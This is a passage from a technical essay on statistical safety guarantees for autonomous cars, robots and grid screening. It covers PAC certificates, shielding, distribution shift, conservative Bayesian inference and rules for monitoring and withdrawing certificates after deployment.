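The guarantee has to hold for all states at once, because a random path may reach a state where a state-by-state guarantee is wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore don't extend their state-by-state results to several steps. Their version that covers all states together needs about 70,000 disturbance samples for 99% safety over 50 steps at 95% confidence, if the certificate has four coefficients. That is far fewer than the 228 million labels in LoBiSaRL's case, but the developer has to supply a complete model of the movement.

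### When risk stops accumulating

If the risk of failure is the same at every step, failure eventually becomes almost certain, so a guarantee for unlimited time needs a place where the risk is zero. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove this in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* for systems with known, continuous dynamics and disturbances within known bounds. In such a system, some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe region contains a *robust invariant set*, a smaller region that no permitted disturbance can push the system out of.

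The method first finds such an invariant set from the dynamics and the bounds, then uses disturbance samples to limit the risk on the way there. If the system reaches the set within K steps, its chance of staying safe forever is at least (1 − p0)^K. With ten steps and a risk of 0.1% per step, that is 99.0%. For a vehicle, the set might be a stationary position in a lay-by, so the developer would only have to count the risk until the car has parked. But if the model leaves out passing lorries, the guarantee doesn't cover the chance that one hits the parked car.

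### One risk budget for the whole run

A fixed tolerance per step can forbid a slightly risky step even when the rest of the run is very safe. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead set one risk limit for the whole run, so a riskier step is allowed if the others are safe enough. They enforce this limit with a *shield*, which is software that blocks actions it can't certify as safe. The shield groups situations into a finite list and samples every action in every situation. It then computes exact binomial intervals for the transition probabilities and plans for the least favourable values within them.

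Suppose a robot has a remaining failure-risk budget of 1%, and an action leads to an empty aisle 90% of the time and a crowded one 10% of the time. The shield can assign a budget of 0.5% to the empty aisle and 5.5% to the crowded one, because the weighted average is still 1%. Each budget must be at least the lowest failure risk the robot can guarantee from that aisle. The robot carries the budget for the aisle it reaches into its next decision, so the limit covers the whole run without a separate tolerance for each step.

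This takes a lot of data. The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples per situation and action. On a grid like LoBiSaRL's, with 400 cells and four moves, 20,000 samples for each cell and move would total 32 million. The developer also has to know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability any possible transition can have, because a possible transition may never occur in the sample.

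In three simulated environments, each with two variants, the shields met their required safety level once there was enough data to build them. Shields that used the estimated probabilities without intervals often missed that level at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation had only 15 episodes for each of three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 6.4%, so the proof is better evidence of the shields' safety than these experiments are.

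The methods need different knowledge and cover different periods:

| Method | What the developer needs | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| LoBiSaRL | A correct GLM, a reference policy and a hard cap on movement | Every step to the end of a run |
| One-step PAC certificate | Independent transitions from across the safe region | The next step, from most states by volume |
| LUCID | Independent transitions and an allowance for estimation error | A fixed number of steps, from a whole starting region |
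| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | One safe control setting, resets and smoothness bounds | Each moment separately |
| Finite-time PAC certificate | Exact dynamics and disturbance samples | A fixed number of steps, from every certified state |
| Infinite-time PAC certificate | Exact dynamics, disturbance bounds and samples | Unlimited time, from every certified state |
| Robust shielding | A finite list of situations, with samples of every action in each | A whole run, within one risk budget |

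Robust shielding best suits a warehouse robot that faces a limited set of situations and has a good simulator. None of the methods fits a car in open traffic well, because the developer doesn't know the exact dynamics of other drivers and the car faces too many different situations. A simulator can place a car in thousands of random states and try every action, which would be impossible on the road, but the resulting guarantee applies only to the simulated car.

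## When deployment differs from the tests

Real cars can also come to differ from the cars an assessor tested. An update changes the software, winter changes the roads, and a new owner drives different routes. Four kinds of change matter:

| What changes | Example | Does the old failure curve, p(x), still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| How often conditions occur | The car moves to a faster route | Yes |
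| The failure curve itself | An update makes the car brake later | No |
| A factor that x leaves out | More encounters happen on ice, which nobody recorded | No, although the car is the same |
| The system's own choices | The software always drives at the highest certified speed | Yes, if x includes every condition that matters |

A *covariate shift* changes how often conditions occur but leaves p(x) the same, while a *conditional shift* changes p(x). Unmeasured factors cause conditional shifts because p(x) averages over everything that x leaves out.

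### What a new mix does to a fitted curve

A covariate shift doesn't bias a logistic curve of the right form. The invented car from the braking example has the same failure probability at 30 km/h whether it drives at that speed once a year or every day. But the estimate may be imprecise at the speeds the car now drives. The test data were most informative near 64 km/h, where the upper 95% limit on the odds of failure was 2.3 times the estimate. At 30 km/h, the limit was 6.7 times the estimate, so a car that moved to slower streets would depend on a much less certain part of the curve.

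If the assumed family of curves doesn't include the true one, the fitted curve depends on the mix of test conditions, even with unlimited data. Halbert White showed in 1982 that the estimates then converge to the curve in that family that is closest to the truth, on average over the tested conditions.

Suppose the invented car also fails to recognise the target in 2% of runs at every speed. Two assessors each test it at two speeds, with half their runs at each, and fit an ordinary logistic curve to an unlimited number of runs:

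| Test speeds (km/h) | Slope per km/h | Estimated 1% boundary (km/h) | True failure rate at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 0.083 | 24.8 | 2.2% |
| 60 and 80 | 0.115 | 34.5 | 2.8% |

No speed meets a 1% tolerance, yet both assessors find one that seems to, and their answers differ by almost 10 km/h.

In 2000, Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed weighting each run's log-likelihood by the ratio of operating to test frequencies, w(x) = e(x) / q(x), as in Michigan's crash-rate test. This gives the curve that fits best over the operating mix, but it reduces precision. For example, if 300 runs are divided equally among 40, 60 and 80 km/h, and the car meets 80%, 15% and 5% of its obstacles at those speeds, the weights are 2.4, 0.45 and 0.15. The 300 runs then give only about as much precision as 150 equally weighted ones. If the curve has the right form, the ordinary fit is more precise in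 large samples, so weighting helps only when the form is wrong. Even then, the weighted curve can be badly wrong at a speed that is rare in operation.

### Limiting the effect of a new mix

The same ratio can correct an average failure rate, but this requires estimating e(x) from driving records after deployment, which is hard when x includes many conditions.

An assessor who knows only that the ratio never exceeds some number M can still limit the damage:

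∫ p(x) e(x) dx = ∫ p(x) w(x) q(x) dx ≤ M ∫ p(x) q(x) dx.

If M is 20, an average failure rate of 0.1% in the tests can rise to at most 2% in operation. A car reaches that limit if it fails only in fog, in 2% of foggy runs, and fog makes up 5% of the tests but all of the later driving. To guarantee a rate of at most 1% in operation, the assessor would have to show a rate of at most 0.05% in the tests. This takes 5,990 runs without a failure at 95% confidence, compared with 299 when the mix of conditions stays the same. If the tests included no fog, the ratio has no upper limit, and the failure rate in operation could be as high as 100%.

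Weighted conformal calibration sets a threshold from held-out runs, weighting each run by the ratio of its likelihood in deployment to its likelihood in testing. When the held-out runs and the next run are ranked together, the chance that the next run holds a given place is proportional to the ratio for the run in that place. Suppose there are 99 held-out runs, so 100 runs are ranked. If the top run has a ratio of 20 and the other 99 ratios add up to 99, the next run has a 20/119 chance of being the top run, or about 17%, instead of the usual 1%. The assessor then needs a stricter threshold or more runs.

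Neither repair works if p(x) changes. If an update raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 5% at every speed and the car keeps its old routes, every weight is 1 and the weighted estimate from the old labels is still 0.1%.

### Thresholds that fail under a new controller

When a system's own decisions change its conditions, nobody knows the ratio in advance. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) studies this problem in power grids. Grid operators need to know whether the loss of any single line would overload another. The largest grid in the study has 1,751 possible outages to check after each control decision. A fast approximation gives each outage a danger score, and operators can skip the full calculation for those with low scores.

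Manoharan set the threshold on past data so that at most 15% of the skipped outages would cause an overload. Under heavier load, the threshold still worked on one of three test grids. On the other two, 50% to 86% of the skipped outages would have caused overloads, because the same score now meant a much higher probability of failure. Updating the threshold after each result didn't solve the problem. On the largest grid, 97% of the dangerous outages had scores that predicted no overload, so no threshold could separate them from the harmless ones.

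Manoharan also replaced a controller that shared out generation proportionally with one that minimised cost, while keeping the demand for power the same. The share of dangerous outages rose from 30% to 61%, and 16.6% of the outages that the old threshold skipped were dangerous, only slightly above the 15% limit. The worst failures came from raising the load, so the evidence about controllers is weaker than the headline result suggests.

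The remedy is to collect fresh labels after every control decision by running the full calculation on a random sample of outages. Starting from the strictest threshold, the software computes the exact binomial upper limit on the overload rate among the sampled outages below that threshold. It loosens the threshold step by step, recomputing the limit each time, and stops before the first threshold whose limit exceeds 15%. With 90% confidence, at most 15% of all the outages below the chosen threshold are dangerous, regardless of what the controller does or how poor the scores are. Poor scores only increase the number of full calculations. Under the new controller, 4.3% of the unchecked outages were dangerous, but the software had to run the full calculation on 84% of outages, compared with 54% under the old threshold.

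If the sample contains no overloads, 90% confidence requires at least 15 sampled outages below the threshold for a limit of 15%, 45 for 5%, and 230 for 1%.

Carmakers can't copy this directly, because grid software can calculate the effect of an outage without causing one, whereas a new pass or fail label for a car often requires a real encounter. The closest equivalents are repeated track tests and human checks of recordings. The recordings have to be a random sample, because selecting only the interesting ones would bias the failure rate.

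### Measured gaps in driving and robotics

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) measured how much driving programs depend on familiar scenes. They built 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. The routes in each pair share a location, traffic and destination, but one contains an unfamiliar change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Seven learned programs drove every route with three random seeds.

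Their success rate fell by 22.8% on average. This is a relative change, as the formula in *BLUE* (2026), another driving study, confirms. In absolute terms, average success fell from 63% to 48%. For the four best learned programs and a rule-based expert, the failure rates were:

| Program | Failures on familiar routes | Failures on changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 15.0% | 42.0% |
| SimLingo | 20.7% | 45.0% |
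| TF++ | 21.5% | 38.9% |
| HiP-AD | 29.3% | 43.3% |
| Rule-based expert | 3.0% | 4.7% |

PlanT 2.0 had the lowest failure rate of the learned programs on familiar routes, but its rate nearly tripled on the changed ones, so leading on familiar tests didn't predict the best results elsewhere. The small increase in the expert's failure rate is weak evidence that written rules generalise, because the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios.

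The four learned programs had the most trouble when they had to make an unusual manoeuvre, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. In one scenario, a wall blocked the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it. All four fell from nearly perfect scores to zero, including TF++, whose laser sensor measures distance directly.

Weighting the results from familiar routes can't predict these failures, because the new objects never appeared on those routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues chose rare and difficult changes, so the 22.8% figure doesn't estimate how much worse a program would do in service. They don't claim the results transfer directly to real roads. If such scenes made up 1% of encounters, the average success rate would fall by only 0.15 percentage points, although the failures could still be severe.

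The ROBOGATE study reports a far larger gap. Kim, the framework's vendor, tested GR00T N1.6, an Nvidia model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. After further training on tabletop tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, the model succeeded in 97.65% of test runs there. The same trained model failed all 68 pick-and-place scenarios in Isaac Sim. The 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate in those scenarios is 4.3%, so chance can't explain the difference.

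The cause is much less clear. Kim says in one place that the tests kept the environment, camera, instructions and starting conditions fixed, but elsewhere lists differences in objects, tables, camera positions, lighting and physics. The model had trained with front and wrist cameras, but Kim describes only one screen-capture camera for the Isaac Sim tests. Software converted the model's outputs into joint movements using fixed scale factors, and a wrong factor could make every grasp miss. All 68 failures were missed grasps, which occurred after an average of 2.2 seconds.

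A fault in the shared set-up could explain why the six other models in the comparison also scored zero, even in the easiest scenarios. Kim rules this out because a scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios. That shows the tasks were possible, but the controller presumably doesn't use the camera images or the conversion of model outputs, so a fault in either could remain. Kim also cites a test in which models that had scored over 90% fell to nearly zero after changes within a single simulator. The new scenes alone might therefore account for much of the gap. Changing one thing at a time, as in Fail2Drive, would show which difference mattered.

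### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

When a car moves to a new environment, assessors usually have some evidence about it, but not enough to justify the single precise prior that a full Bayesian analysis needs. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, they state only a few beliefs, then calculate the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs gives after the tests.

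Suppose an assessor is 80% confident before testing that a car's failure rate is at most 0.01%, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 0.1%. According to a theorem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the worst prior consistent with that initial belief has only two possible failure rates. If the car has no failures in testing, this prior gives 80% probability to a rate of exactly 0.01% and 20% to a rate just over 0.1%. These rates are as close together as the belief and the claim allow, so a clean record does as little as possible to distinguish a good car from a bad one.

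With θ for the initial confidence, g for the better failure rate and p0 for the tolerance, the confidence after n clean runs is

θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p0)^n].

The method reaches 95% confidence after 1,731 runs, compared with 2,995 under the ordinary zero-failure formula. If the assessor starts out only 50% confident, it takes 3,270 runs. The method therefore saves runs only if the assessor can justify a strong belief beforehand.

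In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply the method to a car that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. They use the same two failure rates and 80% initial confidence for each season. They add a 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter, since 9% of summer scenarios are adverse, compared with 14% of winter ones. They report that adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios to 200 clean summer ones raises the confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, and that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

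Both confidence figures are too high to be worst cases. The following prior is consistent with every stated belief:

| Prior probability | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 100% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0% | Just over 0.1% |
| 10% | Just over 0.1% | The same as in winter |

After 1,000 winter scenarios and 200 summer ones without a failure, this prior gives a confidence of 84.7%. Without the winter scenarios, the worst-case confidence is 82.7%. A worst-case method has to include a winter failure rate of 100%, however absurd, because the stated beliefs allow it. On these figures, the winter record replaces at most about 160 summer scenarios, so the reported 120 may still be about right.

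The winter record counts as evidence of safety in summer only because the assessor believes that summer is no worse. The same belief would not justify relying on a summer record when a car moves to winter driving. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

### Accident-free miles that lower confidence

Counting all miles together can hide a change in where the car drives. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, gives an invented example with five road conditions. The model has a separate accident rate for each condition and treats the mix of conditions as uncertain too. Five identical cars then drive 500 miles without an accident, and the expected values change as follows:

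| Condition | Share of miles before | Share after | Accidents per mile before | Accidents per mile after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22.8% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 10% | 22.2% | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 3 | 40% | 24.8% | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 30% | 17.7% | 0.20% | 0.19% |
| 5 | 10% | 12.5% | 0.25% | 0.21% |
| Average | | | 0.229% | 0.245% |

The expected accident rate falls in every condition, but the average rises because the cars drove far more in the worst condition than the assessor had expected. In Popov's analysis, confidence that the average rate is at most 0.2% falls from 41% to 36%. It rises instead to 56% under a model that treats all miles alike, and to 54% under conservative Bayesian inference.

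Whether the lower figure is right depends on why the cars drove where they did. Popov's model gives the original estimate of the mix the weight of only 100 miles, so the 500 new miles outweigh it. If those miles are typical of future driving, the risk is higher than the assessor thought. But if engineers deliberately sent the cars to difficult roads, the miles contain no information about customers' routes, and the average would fall to 0.195% with the original mix. The model also assumes that a clean record in one condition is no evidence about the others, which is probably too pessimistic.

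Popov concludes that conservative Bayesian inference isn't always conservative. Salako and Muhammad (2026) reply in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that it gives the worst case only for a given model and set of evidence. If the assessor leaves road conditions out of the model, the worst-case guarantee doesn't cover them.

Their own study concerns missing detail about failures. A safety monitor in an automated car can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a record may show only that it failed. The missing detail makes no difference until a failure occurs. After one failure, an assessor who doesn't know its type can regain 95% confidence with enough clean decisions, but an assessor who knows the type may never regain it. This can happen if the stated beliefs set a minimum only for the total failure rate,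 because the worst prior can then give a good monitor no chance of making that type of error, so that one such error proves the monitor is bad.

An assessor who can also justify a minimum probability for each type of error avoids this problem. Even so, if the failure came after 900 billion failure-free decisions, recovery would take about 10 trillion more, roughly 1,000 times as many as when the type is unknown. These extreme numbers come from extreme priors, so they reflect how little the stated beliefs rule out more than how bad the monitor is. But they show that ignoring detail isn't necessarily cautious. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures among the types and using the lowest.

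They also find that if the assessor has any doubt that the monitor's decisions are independent, worst-case confidence in the monitor first rises with more clean decisions and later falls towards zero, because a very long clean record may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

### Monitoring after approval

Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between major updates or changes of environment, so anyone using the results has to notice when that period ends. A change in measured conditions is fairly easy to detect, because every encounter provides data, whether or not the car fails. If the share of encounters in fog rises from 5% to 15%, the expected number in a sample of 200 rises from 10 to 30.

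Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, proposes monitoring each car separately. Each car's expected accident rate is calculated from the fleet-wide rate in each road condition and the car's own mix of conditions. In the 500-mile example, a car that drove 7 of its 100 miles in the worst condition would have an expected accident rate of 0.19% per mile, compared with 0.26% for one that drove 45 miles there. If the approved limit were 0.2%, the manufacturer could restrict the second car without recalling the first. Traditional safety reviews collect data for a year or longer, which Popov considers a risk in itself.

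Such monitoring works only if the car can recognise the conditions it is operating in. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, says that reliably detecting when a car has left its approved conditions is a serious technical problem.

A rise in p(x) is much harder to detect, because the evidence consists of rare failures. Suppose an authority certifies a car at one failure per million encounters and withdraws the certificate if two failures ever occur within 180,000 encounters of each other. A fleet of 1,000 cars has 100 encounters per car per day. If failures are independent, the average delays are:

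| True failures per million encounters | Encounters before withdrawal | Failures by then | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as certified | 7.1 million | 7.1 | 71 days |
| 2 | 2.2 million | 4.3 | 22 days |
| 10 | 220,000 | 2.2 | 2 days |
| 100 | 20,000 | 2.0 | 5 hours |

The rule detects a large rise quickly but takes three weeks to detect a doubling. It also withdraws a good car's certificate about every ten weeks. A stricter condition for withdrawal would reduce false alarms but lengthen delays. With data from only one car, detecting even a tenfold rise would take about six years. Near misses can reveal a problem sooner, but an update can also change how often near misses become crashes.

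### Updates and withdrawal

The authority knows when the software changes, so it doesn't have to wait for failures. The certificate can lapse automatically with each update until the new version has passed its own tests. A company that updates its software every month would then need 3,588 failure-free runs a year to keep showing a failure rate below 1% at just one test condition.

After a software update, replaying old scenarios in a simulator can reduce track testing. The new version's failure rate can't exceed the old one's by more than the share of runs that the old version passes and the new one fails. If 2,995 independent replays include no such run, the increase is at most 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the simulated conditions, and the simulator has to represent whatever the update changed.

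The company can then release the update to a few cars first. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes *confidence bootstrapping*, a proposal by Bishop and colleagues that uses conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk at each stage of a gradual release. The ordinary zero-failure formula illustrates the idea. After 10,000 encounters without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, which allows up to a 26% chance of a failure in the next 1,000 encounters. After 100,000 encounters without a failure, the limit allows up to a 3% chance.

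An authority should set the rules for withdrawal before the certificate takes effect, because a company under commercial pressure will explain away each failure afterwards. The rules could require suspension when the ratio of operating to test frequencies exceeds the assumed maximum, or when failures cluster as in the two-failure rule. They must also specify what the cars do next. Popov suggests stopping the affected cars or at least warning their users. After a faulty update, returning to the previous certified version may be safer than stopping a whole fleet in traffic, provided the roads haven't changed too.
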